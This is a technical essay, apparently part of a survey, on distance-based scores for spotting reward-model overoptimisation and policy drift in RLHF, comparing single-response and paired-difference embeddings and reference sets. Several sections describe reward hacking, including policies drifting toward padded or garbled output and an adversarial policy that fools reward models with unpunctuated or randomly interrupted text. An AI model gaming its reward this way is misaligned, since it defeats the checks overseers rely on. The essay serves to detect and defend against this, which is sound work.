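Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *Rainproof*, call per-class scoring "a priori impossible" for text generation, because the classes would have to be individual tokens or some unknown grouping. Responses can be grouped by prompt, but this requires generating and embedding k responses for each one. With a fixed reference policy and a frozen encoder, the developer does this only once per prompt. GRPO already draws several responses per prompt, but they come from the current policy, so their average drifts with the policy and centring on it would subtract that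 drift.

A small number of reference responses, k, is enough for many purposes. Their average has its own sampling error, which raises the covariance of e − c(x) to (1 + 1/k)Σ_within. With this larger covariance, the drift of 4 is measured as 2.8 with one reference response, 3.6 with four and 3.9 with sixteen.

Centring without changing the covariance does not solve the problem. In the second row of the table, the prompt's mean already equals the overall mean, so subtracting it changes nothing, and only the switch to Σ_within raises the score from 0.4 to 4. The batch method that Zhang and colleagues prefer has the same problem. It subtracts the average embedding of reference responses from the average embedding of the policy's responses, which largely cancels the variation due to the prompt if both averages cover the same prompts. However, it scales the result by the matrix M, which sums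 over all prompts and so includes the between-prompt variation. In the example, a difference of 4 would still be divided by at least 10.

The reference responses still helped. When Zhang and colleagues compared the method with and without them, the version with references won 74% and lost 17% on Reddit summaries. On dialogue, where the references varied in quality, it won 36.5% and lost 30.5%. These results reflect the whole training method, so they don't show how much the distance itself improved.

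### Borrowing responses from similar prompts

A developer who can't obtain new responses can restrict the reference set to existing responses to similar prompts. *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (2021) tests a similar restriction in image classification. It replaces Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. One version looks for neighbours only within a class, and it did well for some networks.

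This helps more when the selected prompts are more similar to the new one. In the running example, if their means vary around the new prompt's mean with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, the total standard deviation is √2 and the drift of 4 gets a score of 2.8. If the means vary with a standard deviation of 3, the score is only 1.3. On an unfamiliar topic, even the closest prompts are far from the new one, so the score will again partly measure how new the prompt is.

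In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test with language models. They used templates for mathematics, finance and engineering problems, such as a cooking problem in which the name, the food and the numbers can vary. For each response, the reference set was 200 correct responses by the same model to other versions of the problem. They embedded each response by averaging its token vectors about two-thirds of the way through the network, then checked whether distance from the reference set predicted a wrong answer. The results below are AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 100,000 problems in each dataset. An AUROC here is the probability that a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one.

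| Score | Mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Edit distance to the closest reference | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Distance to the 10th nearest neighbour | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity of the response | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the model, was slightly worse than guessing. Scores that used only the problem, such as its perplexity, were also close to chance. Errors became more serious as distance increased, from small arithmetic slips to complete breakdowns in reasoning. Mondorf and colleagues also searched the templates for versions that produced large distances, and accuracy fell by up to five times as much as with random versions.

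All the distances in the table use the same grouping by template, so the figures don't show how much the grouping contributes. The setting is also favourable, because each problem has one correct answer and the reference set contains only responses known to be correct. Edit distance came within 0.04 of Mahalanobis distance without using an embedding, which is a useful warning for anyone choosing an encoder.

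### Subtracting a background distance

Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to remove variation unrelated to whether an example is unfamiliar. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) takes the squared distance to a class mean under the within-class covariance and subtracts the squared distance to the overall mean under the pooled covariance. Ren and colleagues designed the method for images that are only slightly unfamiliar. In one test, such images stood out in the 120 directions with the most variance, while hundreds of other directions added noise. The subtraction raised AUROC from 75% to 81%.

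The subtraction often helped less in networks fine-tuned for the task. With the language encoder BERT, it raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar user requests from 75.5% to 92.0% before fine-tuning, but lowered it slightly, from 97.9% to 97.6%, after fine-tuning. On a genomics test, it still added 16 points after fine-tuning. A reward model is also a fine-tuned network, though its training has no classes.

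For detecting policy drift, the subtraction can do harm. Treat prompts as classes and consider a drift of size d along one axis, for a prompt at the overall mean. The relative score is

d²/v_within − d²/(v_within + v_between),

where v stands for variance along that axis. In the running example this is 16 − 0.16, so the subtraction hardly matters. On an axis where prompts don't differ at all, v_between is zero and the relative score is exactly zero, however far the response has drifted. A habit such as ending every summary with "pls halp" may well lie along an axis of this kind, since it has little to do with the topic of the post.

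In their 2022 work on summarisation and translation, Ren and colleagues could not use this formula directly, because text outputs have no class labels. They fitted one Gaussian to all training outputs and another to the model's outputs for broad web text, then subtracted the squared distance to the second from the squared distance to the first. For a summarisation model trained on BBC articles, the subtraction raised the AUROC for detecting CNN articles from 0.651 to 0.828 when they embedded the input, but only from 0.944 to 0.958 when they embedded the output. The first Gaussian still pools all prompts, so before any subtraction the drift of 4 adds an average of only 0.16 to the squared distance. The high AUROCs are for articles from new sources, where inputs and outputs change together, so they don't show that the score would detect drift on fixed prompts.

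*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses plain and relative distance as scores for text generation. Good results on one task may not carry over to another. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty scores, including distances from training data, on three language models and four tasks. The scores' link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak, though this finding is about the scores as a group, not Mahalanobis distance in particular.

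A better background for this purpose is the prompt's own distance. Let z be the prompt's embedding, and fit one Gaussian to z and e stacked into a single vector. Then

D²(z, e) − D²(z) = (e − ê(z))ᵀ Σ_rest⁻¹ (e − ê(z)),

where D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance, ê(z) is the best linear prediction of the response embedding from the prompt embedding, and Σ_rest is the covariance left over after that prediction. This is centring with a predicted c(x), and it needs no new responses. If the prediction leaves prompt means uncertain by a standard deviation of 2, the drift of 4 scores 1.8. That is well below 4 but much better than 0.4. The subtraction of D²(z) matters only when comparing responses to different prompts, since on a single prompt it cancels like any other prompt-only term.

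### One reference, many styles, several turns

With only one reference response, the centred embedding is the difference between two responses' embeddings, whether the reference is a fresh sample or a labelled response, so any quirk in the reference affects the score. The drift of 4 scores 2.8 if the reference is at the prompt's mean, 1.4 if the reference is 2 units off in the direction of the drift, and 4.2 if it is 2 units off in the opposite direction. If similar prompts give an estimate of c(x) with an error of 1, averaging that estimate with the single reference raises the typical score from 2.8 to 3.3.

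A single reference per prompt is also enough to detect drift in a whole batch. Over 64 prompts, the error in the average difference has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so an average drift of 4 is easy to detect. But you can't tell from the average which responses drifted, and drifts in opposite directions cancel.

A prompt with many valid styles of answer is harder, because its responses can form separate clusters, just as code and cooking answers do. Suppose half the reference poems about the sea are haiku and half are sonnets, with means at −5 and 5 and a standard deviation of 1 within each style. A response at 0 resembles neither style, but it scores 0 because it is at the overall mean. Darrin and colleagues found that the assumption that embeddings form a single cluster does not hold for text generation.

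Distance to the nearest reference response for the same prompt would handle the two styles correctly only if the references include both. If one valid style makes up 10% of ordinary responses, five references will miss it 59% of the time, and a penalty on distance would then push the policy away from that valid style. Mondorf and colleagues' result that Mahalanobis distance beats nearest neighbours may not apply here, because correct solutions to the problems they used follow the same steps.

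Sharing Σ_within across prompts causes a related problem, because some prompts allow much more variety than others. With a shared standard deviation of 1, an ordinary sonnet scores 5, while an answer to a factual question scores only 1 even if it is five standard deviations from the mean for that question, where answers vary by 0.2. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes EigenScore, which treats the spread of internal vectors across several sampled responses as itself a sign of uncertainty. A developer could use a prompt's spread to rescale its distances, but estimating the spread takes more references than estimating the mean.

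In a multi-turn conversation, a reference model that continues from the policy's first answer may pick up the style of that answer. Suppose the policy has drifted by 4, and the reference model shifts by 3 in the same direction after reading the drifted first answer. The policy's second answer then gets a distance of only 1. Having the reference model write every answer from the start avoids this, but the user's later messages were written in response to answers that the reference model never gave, so the developer would also need to simulate the user.

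Borrowing from similar prompts is also harder with long conversations, which seldom resemble one another closely. The dialogue tests in *Rainproof* expose an agent to an unexpected type of conversation, which is a change of topic rather than drift on familiar topics. The simplest check is to compute centred distances only on first answers, where the prompt contains nothing the policy wrote, but this would miss drift that appears only later in a conversation.

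## Chosen-minus-rejected differences as the unit

Centring a response on one reference response gives a difference vector. Reward model training is another reason to use these vectors, because preference labels contain information only about differences between responses to the same prompt.

### What preference labels determine

The argument has four steps.

1. The Bradley-Terry loss on a labelled triple depends on the two scores only through the gap r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected).
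2. For any function s(x) of the prompt alone, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + s(x) therefore fit the labels equally well, however many labels there are.
3. With a linear head, the gap is w · d, where d = e(x, chosen) − e(x, rejected). If a direction u is perpendicular to every training difference, adding a multiple of u to w leaves the loss unchanged. The labels therefore determine w only along the difference vectors.
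4. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning don't depend on s(x) either, for the same reason that a prompt penalty cancels. An error in s(x) is harmless during optimisation, so a warning score should leave it out.

The term s(x) is not identifiable from the labels. For example, one reward model might score two summaries of the gymnastics post 3 and 1, and two summaries of the landlord post 2 and 0. Another might score the gymnastics summaries 103 and 101, and the landlord summaries −48 and −50. Both models give every label the same probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point for a single constant added to all scores, but when each label compares responses to the same prompt, every prompt has its own free constant.

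Comparisons between responses to different prompts would remove this freedom. The Bradley-Terry model allows them, but most preference datasets don't contain them. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) report in *Reviving The Classics* that including such comparisons made labelling significantly more efficient.

In a real network, the third step holds only approximately. Two responses to one prompt rarely have the same value on any coordinate, so even a coordinate that mostly encodes the topic varies a little within prompts. Suppose the training differences have a typical size of 0.1 along a topic coordinate and 1 along a helpfulness coordinate. They then contain 100 times as much information about the helpfulness weight as about the topic weight, so the labels still determine the topic weight, but much less precisely.

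### The covariance of differences

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn the third step into an error bound. They assume that the embeddings are fixed and that some weights v give the true reward exactly. From n training differences d₁, …, dₙ they compute

Σ_diff = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ dᵢᵀ.

Let A = Σ_diff + λI, where λ is a small positive number that keeps A invertible (it isn't the penalty price λ used earlier). With probability at least 1 − δ,

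‖w − v‖_A ≤ C √[(m + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²],

where m is the number of dimensions, C is a constant and B is an upper limit on the length of the weight vectors. If L is the limit on the length of an embedding, then γ = 1/(2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)).

For two new responses to the same prompt with difference d, the error in the predicted reward gap is at most this bound times √(dᵀA⁻¹d). The square root is a distance score for the pair, and it is smaller the more the training differences varied along d.

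The bound is too loose to serve as an error bar, because the factor 1/γ is about 10 when LB = 2 and about 150 when LB = 5. It is still useful for identifying which differences are riskier than others.

Shen and colleagues give a sharper version for large samples. They point out that fitting w is a logistic regression on the difference vectors, so the usual theory gives the information in the data as

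Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢ dᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the model's probability for the label on pair i. A pair with equal scores has a weight of 0.25, while a pair with a gap of 5 has a weight of 0.007. Easy comparisons therefore contribute little even when the two embeddings are far apart. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result says little about how good either is.

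### A worked example

Take embeddings with three coordinates, (topic, helpfulness, length), and set λ = 1. The reward model has trained on two comparisons with differences (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). In the first pair, the chosen response was more helpful. In the second, it was both more helpful and longer. Without the division by n and the p(1 − p) weights, the matrix is

M_diff = I + (0, 2, 0)(0, 2, 0)ᵀ + (0, 1, 1)(0, 1, 1)ᵀ,

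with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 6, 1) and (0, 1, 2). Two new responses to a prompt with topic value 5 have embeddings (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 3). The first is slightly more helpful than a plain answer, and the second is just longer. The plain answer, (5, 0, 0), is the partner for the differences.

| Vector scored | Squared score, λ = 1 | Squared score, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0), response alone | 25.18 | 2,500.25 |
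| (5, 0, 3), response alone | 29.91 | 2,511.11 |
| (0, 1, 0), first response minus partner | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0, 3), second response minus partner | 4.91 | 11.11 |

The two responses look about equally risky when each is scored alone, because the topic contributes 25 to both scores. No comparison tested the topic weight, but that weight doesn't affect which response wins. When each response's partner is subtracted before scoring, the longer response scores 27 times as high as the more helpful one. Length never varied on its own in training, so the labels are weak evidence about whether people prefer longer answers.

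Reducing λ makes the comparison of single responses worse. The topic contribution is 25/λ, so it grows without limit as λ shrinks, while the scores of the two differences barely exceed 0.25 and 11.11. Zhu and colleagues give a smaller example with one prompt and two responses, at (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the only training difference is along the second coordinate. The score of the first response alone goes to infinity as λ goes to zero, but the score of the difference between the two responses never exceeds 1.

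Their method subtracts the same vector for every prompt, and they suggest using the most common embedding in the data. This works because their penalty applies to the policy's average embedding over all prompts, where differences between topics average out. But to score a single response, a developer has to subtract an embedding from the same prompt.

A pair with a high difference score is also a useful one to label. Zhu and colleagues propose labelling the pairs whose differences past comparisons cover least well. In the example, labelling the second response and its partner once would reduce the squared score from 4.91 to 0.83. Shen and colleagues tested a related rule, which chooses the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of the information matrix. Across two datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, rules of this kind were among the best of the eight they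 compared. This is evidence that last-layer differences indicate where labels are missing, but the experiments didn't test whether those differences detect overoptimised responses.

By contrast, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a distribution for the estimated reward of a single response. It assumes conditions that make the information matrix invertible. In the worked example, the matrix is not invertible without λ because its topic row is all zeros. In a real network, the matrix may be invertible but have some very small eigenvalues, which give very wide intervals in those directions.

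### When the matrix sums single responses

The matrix M of Zhang and colleagues adds up e eᵀ over single responses, both chosen and rejected. Write e₁ and e₂ for the embeddings of a pair, d for their difference and t for their sum. Then

e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ = ½ d dᵀ + ½ t tᵀ.

The first term reflects what the comparison tested, while the second mostly reflects what the two responses share, which the label gives no information about. As a result, a direction can look well covered under M just because both responses in a pair are far along it.

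For example, a prompt might ask for a long essay and have a chosen response at (0, 1, 10) and a rejected one at (0, 0, 10). The two responses are equally long, so the comparison contains no information about whether length is good. With λ = 1, a new difference of (0, 0, 3) has a squared score of 9 under M_diff but only 0.06 under M.

This affects the error bound in the first section, ‖w − v‖_M times the distance score. The inequality holds for any invertible M of this kind, but Zhang and colleagues also need ‖w − v‖_M to stay below a limit. For that they adapt a result about problems in which each action has its own observed outcome, which preference labels don't provide. If w and v differ along a direction that no comparison tests, ‖w − v‖_M can keep growing as more responses are added to M.

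The batch method described in the previous section, called AdvPO, partly corrects for this. Let g be the policy's average embedding minus that of the reference responses. AdvPO finds the weights that are worst for the policy within a confidence region ‖w′ − w‖_M ≤ b and maximises the reward under those. The minimum has a closed form, which gives the objective

w · g − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

minus the usual KL penalty. In plain reinforcement learning, subtracting the reward of a fixed reference response would cancel like any other prompt-only term. Here it matters because the search for the worst weights happens after the subtraction.

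In the worked example, suppose that b = 1, the distance uses M_diff, and the policy's average embedding is (5, 0, 3). Without references, the topic weight falls by 0.91 in the worst case and the length weight by only 0.30. With references at (5, 0, 0), the topic weight stays the same and the length weight falls by 0.74. The total penalty falls from 5.5 to 2.2, and all of it now comes from features on which the policy and the references differ. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that references prevent the method from being "overly or wrongly pessimistic".

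#### Gold-reward and win-rate results for AdvPO

For the gold-reward experiments, Zhang and colleagues split each of two datasets in half. A gold model labelled the first half, with 30% of pairs mislabelled at random. They trained a smaller reward model on these labels, then ran PPO on the second half for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty, to provoke severe overoptimisation. The reward model's score kept rising while the gold reward started to fall. The uncertainty of single responses tracked this gap better than the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did, particularly on Reddit summaries.

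The single-response score worked here despite the problem with M, probably because all the prompts came from the same collection. Averaged over many prompts, the topic's contribution stays roughly constant, and the trend comes from the responses. The score could still rank individual responses to different prompts badly.

AdvPO kept the gold reward high and stopped the uncertainty from climbing. The result on uncertainty is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues chose the size of the confidence region partly to make the uncertainty level off.

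They also trained policies against reward models fitted to human labels and compared the responses in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair twice with the order swapped, and three people voted when its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost.

| AdvPO against | Reddit summaries, won–lost | Dialogue, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 75–18 | 31–20 |
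| PPO with reference responses | 55–39 | 35.5–25 |
| PPO with a penalty on each response | 67–30 | 36–24.5 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 74–17 | 36.5–30.5 |

The last row is the comparison from the previous section, an ablation that removes only the references. It is the most direct evidence on the choice of unit, but the 6-point lead on dialogue, measured on 200 prompts, is only about one standard error.

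The second row makes the ablation harder to interpret. Plain PPO with references should have the same optimum as plain PPO, since the reference's reward cancels. Yet on summaries, AdvPO beat plain PPO by 57 points and PPO with references by only 16, which is less than two standard errors with 100 prompts. References therefore seem to have helped training in some way unrelated to uncertainty, perhaps by reducing noise, and this may explain part of the 57-point gap in the last row.

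### Embedding the two responses together

A pair can also be embedded as a unit without subtraction. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a preference model that takes the prompt and both responses as one text and predicts the reward gap directly. The paper uses the last token's vector, h(x, y₁, y₂), as the embedding of the pair.

They choose pairs because they consider the uncertainty of a single response's reward ill-posed. Even with infinite data, training could return r(x, y) or r(x, y) + s(x), because the labels fit both equally well. Several reward models may therefore give the same response different scores only because their offsets differ. The reward gap between two responses to the same prompt doesn't depend on the offset, so the training data can determine it for the kinds of pairs they cover.

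Their model, SNGP-PM, applies a spectral-normalised Gaussian process, a method designed to make uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. It limits how strongly the network's layers can stretch their inputs and turns h into a vector φ of random cosine features. The uncertainty of a pair is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ), where Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ.

Here τ and λ are constants, and the sum runs over the training pairs. This is almost the same formula as Shen and colleagues' information matrix, with φ in place of the difference vector. The method then divides the predicted gap by u, which brings the preference probability closer to 50% for unfamiliar pairs.

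Xu and colleagues trained the model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human preference pairs and tested it on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. RM-Bench contains 11,943 comparisons designed to lower the scores of reward models that prefer style over correct content. The uncertainty scores were higher on both benchmarks than on the training and validation pairs. When they divided the benchmark pairs into ten equal groups by uncertainty, accuracy tended to be lower in the more uncertain groups. Adding the uncertainty calculation lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

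They then sent the pairs above an uncertainty threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower language model that reasons before it judges. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs. These are the accuracies on RM-Bench.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
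| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Uncertainty routing used 44.1% of the judge calls needed to judge every pair and obtained 69% of the improvement, compared with 45% for random routing. On RewardBench, it used 42.5% of the calls and raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, while random routing reached 89.1% and the judge itself scored 92.3%.

The effect on a trained policy was small. Without the judge, the policy won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions. It won 29.8% with 18.3% of pairs routed to the judge by uncertainty, and 28.5% with a similar number routed at random. On MT-Bench, random routing matched the best uncertainty result at one of the three thresholds.

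These results show that the pair score is informative, but not that it beats a single-response score, because they compare it only with random routing. Since the vector h also encodes the prompt, which subtraction would largely remove, the score may be high because the topic is new. The judge was much stronger than the preference model on mathematics and code, so a router that just sent more of those pairs to the judge would also have beaten random routing overall.

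*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes PURM, a method that does learn an uncertainty for single responses from ordinary preference pairs. Its network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the probability of a label depends on the two responses only through μ₁ − μ₂ and σ₁² + σ₂². Adding the same constant to the means of all responses to a prompt still leaves these probabilities unchanged, but the variances are more constrained. One pair determines at most the sum of its two variances, but with three responses to a prompt, the three pairwise sums determine each variance. For example, if the sums are 5 for A and B, 6 for A and C, and 9 for B and C, then the variances of A, B and C are 1, 4 and 5.

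Xu and colleagues' objection is therefore correct about the level of the reward, but it doesn't rule out every uncertainty attached to a single response. The problem with PURM's σ is instead that it comes from a network trained on familiar pairs, so it may be wrong on unfamiliar responses too.

### How much reward models disagree about differences

If the offset s(x) is unconstrained in practice, reward models trained with different random seeds should disagree more about single scores than about differences. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) measured both kinds of disagreement in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. They trained ten reward models independently on the same data with the same settings, then scored the chosen and rejected responses in four parts of RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. For each input, they computed the variance across the ten models.

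| Part of RewardBench | Mean variance of the chosen response's score | Mean variance of chosen minus rejected | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 56% |
| Chat, hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 16% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 28% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 2% |

The difference between the chosen and rejected scores has a lower variance than a single score in all four parts. If the models' errors on the two responses were independent, it would have about twice the variance. On reasoning, the median variance is 4.44 for a single score and 0.01 for the difference. Assuming that scores for rejected responses vary as much as those for chosen ones, the correlation between a model's two errors is about 0.72 on chat and 0.99 on reasoning. Most of the models' disagreement about a single score therefore does not affect which response scores higher.

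The smaller variance could have other causes. Each model might have one constant offset for all prompts, which would also cancel in a difference. To distinguish this from an offset that varies by prompt, a developer could subtract each model's average score over all prompts and check how much variance in the single scores remains. Pairs of nearly identical responses would also produce low variances, because any smooth reward model gives both responses nearly the same score.

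The remaining disagreement is also an incomplete guide to error, because models can agree about a difference and all be wrong about it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary data can give very different rewards once optimisation has shifted the responses. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted when an ensemble supplied the reward, because all of its members made similar errors.

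Banerjee and colleagues recognise that rewards matter only up to a constant offset per prompt, but their training method only partly accounts for this. For each response, they subtract a weighted average of the rewards for that prompt, then divide by σ²(x, y), the ensemble variance of the response's own score. The subtraction removes the offset from the reward, but the variance still includes it. Suppose the variances without the offset are 0.1 for one response and 1 for another, and the shared offset has a variance of 4. The method divides by 4.1 and 5, so it treats the two rewards as almost equally reliable, despite the tenfold difference in the variances that matter for comparing them.

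The method still did well in the paper's experiments. When a 7-billion-parameter policy was allowed to move furthest from its starting point, ordinary PPO had a 0.643 probability of leaving it worse than the reference policy under a gold reward, compared with 0.047 for the method. Subtracting a multiple of the same variance from the reward gave 0.623. Single-response variances can evidently help despite the offset, but their benefit depends heavily on how a method uses them. Including the covariance between responses to the same prompt would remove the offset from the variance as well.

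### Problems with using differences

Computing a difference requires a second response, which a deployed system may not have. Getting one during training takes little extra work. Best-of-N already has N responses to compare, and methods such as GRPO draw several per prompt. Xu and colleagues use a relative of GRPO in which the advantage of response i is the average of r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ) over the other responses j, so the policy update is itself based on pairwise reward differences. When there is only one response, the developer can store or generate a second one for comparison and embed it once.

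A response's score depends on its partner. In the worked example, the response (5, 1, 0) has a squared score of 0.18 against the plain answer. If the partner is (5, 0, 3) instead, the difference is (0, 1, −3) and the score rises to 5.64. Centring on several responses to the prompt reduces this dependence. The choice of which collection to draw them from is separate.

A more serious problem arises when responses are bad in the same way. Suppose a policy has learned to pad its answers, and all four of its responses to a prompt are near (5, 0, 3). Each has a squared score of about 4.91 against the plain answer, but their scores against one another are close to zero. These low scores are correct for ranking the four responses, since under the linear model any error in the length weight affects them all almost equally. But they don't warn a developer that the policy has drifted. That requires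 a partner that stays the same when the policy changes.

Xu and colleagues' joint embedding might do better when both summaries are garbled. Subtraction cancels the garbling, but a network that reads the two summaries together could still place the pair far from ordinary pairs. The joint embedding requires more computation, because four responses make 12 ordered pairs and each needs its own pass through the network. Its score also depends on the topic.

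A new pair's difference also has an arbitrary sign, because nobody knows which response is better. The training differences are all chosen minus rejected, and their mean isn't zero, so an ordinary Mahalanobis distance from that mean depends on the order of subtraction. Suppose the training differences along one axis have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A new difference of 1 then has a distance of 0, but the same pair subtracted in the opposite order has a distance of 2.

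Including every training difference in both directions fixes this by making the mean zero. The distance in this example is then 0.71 in either order. M_diff already has this symmetry, since d and −d have the same outer product and the same score. Joint embeddings don't have it. Xu and colleagues train on both orders. To score a pair, they average the two uncertainties and take half the difference between the two predicted gaps.

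The last objection is that the linear argument treats the embeddings as fixed, while in practice training changes the whole network. Zhu and colleagues mention this and keep the embeddings fixed only to simplify the analysis. The first two steps of the argument don't depend on it, since any reward model, linear or not, can absorb a prompt-only term without changing the loss. The third step needs modification. For a small change Δθ in all the network's weights θ, the reward gap changes by approximately

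[∇r(x, chosen) − ∇r(x, rejected)] · Δθ,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The relevant vector is still a difference, but it has one coordinate for every weight in the network. The part belonging to the head's weights w is exactly e(x, chosen) − e(x, rejected). A last-layer difference score is therefore the part of a larger score that takes little compute, and it leaves out errors in the layers below.

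That omission matters most when the network gives two different responses nearly the same embedding. Their difference is close to zero, and no score computed from it can reveal a problem, so the method relies on an encoder that gives such responses distinct embeddings. The developer should also compute the training differences with the reward model's final weights. An earlier checkpoint may use different directions for the same features, and the matrix would then describe a different embedding space from that of the new responses.

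## Preference data or reference-policy samples as the reference set

Whatever the unit, a developer has to choose a reference set to measure its distance from, usually the preference dataset or samples from the reference policy. Distance from the preference dataset indicates whether the reward model was trained on similar responses, while distance from the reference policy's samples indicates whether the starting model would have written the response.

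The two reference sets often give similar results, because the SFT model may have generated most of the labelled responses, as in the data labelled by Ouyang and colleagues' contractors. The results differ when the labelled responses come from other sources, or when the policy answers prompts unlike any in the preference data.

### Four combinations of near and far

| Example | From preference data | From reference-policy samples | Is the reward likely to be accurate? |
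|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT summary of a Reddit post, with many labelled neighbours | Near | Near | Yes |
| Repetitive spam of a kind that labellers rejected | Near | Far | Yes, and it should be low |
| Ordinary SFT answer on a topic nobody labelled | Far | Near | Unknown |
| A new kind of garbled text that nobody labelled | Far | Far | Unknown, and optimisation favours the overrated cases |

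The two distances lead to the same recommendation for the ordinary summary and the new garbled text, so the choice of reference set matters only for the other two examples.

Spam that labellers rejected is in the reward model's training data but far from samples of the reference policy, here the SFT model. A penalty on distance from the SFT samples would lower the spam's score further, which does no harm because its reward is already low. However, a very good answer from a human expert or a stronger model can also be far from the SFT samples. Suppose the preference dataset contains many such answers, marked as chosen. A new answer of this kind has a reward of 5, a distance of 1 from the preference data and a distance of 8 from the SFT samples, while an ordinary answer has a reward of 2 and a distance of 1 from both. With λ = 0.5, a penalty on distance from the preference data gives totals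 of 4.5 for the very good answer and 1.5 for the ordinary one. A penalty on distance from the SFT samples gives 1 and 1.5, so the policy learns to avoid the better answer.

The reverse case is an ordinary SFT answer on a topic with no preference labels. If people labelled only summaries and the prompt is about tax law, the answer is close to the SFT samples. That suggests the reward is reliable, although the reward model has never been corrected on tax law. Distance from the preference data is large and correctly signals the gap. If every answer to the prompt is about equally far from the preference data, a penalty based on that distance cancels, so the distance is more useful as a reason to get labels or use another judge. This case is also less common when the unit is a difference vector, because two SFT answers about tax law may differ mainly in helpfulness, which comparisons of summaries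 do cover.

### The case for preference data

Only labels reduce the reward model's error, and a rejected response contributes as much to a label as a chosen one. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, (helpfulness, repetition), and the only training comparison has difference (2, 0). With λ = 1, the matrix M_diff from the previous section has 5 and 1 on its diagonal, so a spam response that differs from a plain answer by (0, 4) has a squared score of 16. If a labeller then compares a plain answer with a similar spam response and rejects the spam, this adds the difference (0, −4). The second diagonal entry rises to 17, and the squared score falls to 0.94. If repetition has a standard deviation of 0.5 among SFT samples, the spam is 8 standard deviations from them both before and after the label.

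*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that attacks a target reward model. The policy has to write responses that the target scores above the average SFT response but that a second reward model scores low. Well-known reward models gave high scores to its responses without punctuation and to those with random text in the middle.

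They then added about 1,000 of these attacks to the preference dataset as rejected responses, each paired with an SFT response as the chosen one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. With the new reward models, policies could train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. Labelling moved this text from the last row of the table to the second.

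Wu and Choudhury's bound on reward error, described earlier, also measures distance from labelled data. Their algorithm pools the chosen and rejected responses into one source set before estimating the Wasserstein distance.

A reward can be inaccurate even near labelled data. The labels may be noisy, and Bukharin and colleagues added pairs without a person checking each one before training. The distance also doesn't measure how well the reward model fitted its labels. A developer can check the fit by testing whether the model ranks the nearest labelled pairs correctly.

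### The case for policy samples

Policy samples require prompts and computation but no labels. A developer can generate them for the prompts in use, which the preference dataset may not cover, and can draw as many per prompt as centring requires. A preference dataset often has only two responses per prompt. Policy samples are also available when a reward model's weights have been released but its training data has not.

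Reference-policy samples also have an advantage for monitoring drift, because the initial policy's responses are typical of the reference set by construction. Any later rise in distance must therefore come from a change in the policy or the prompts. If other models wrote the labelled responses, distance from the preference data may already be high at the first step. Miao and colleagues' outlier test has this advantage because it uses SFT responses as its reference set.

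A developer can combine the two sets by measuring distance from the preference data and setting the threshold from SFT samples. Few of the starting policy's responses then exceed the threshold, even if all of them are some way from the labelled data. Bukharin and colleagues also set a threshold from SFT samples, but their score is based on disagreement between two reward models instead of distance. They keep an attack only if its score is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for SFT responses.

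Their results also suggest why a threshold may work better than a penalty on every response. Among ordinary SFT responses, the disagreement score had a correlation of −0.05 with the gold reward, so penalizing those responses would have mostly added noise. Among the attacks, the correlation was −0.70. However, the attacks came from a policy trained to make the two reward models disagree, and the correlation may be weaker for responses from normal training.

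### A predictor trained on policy samples

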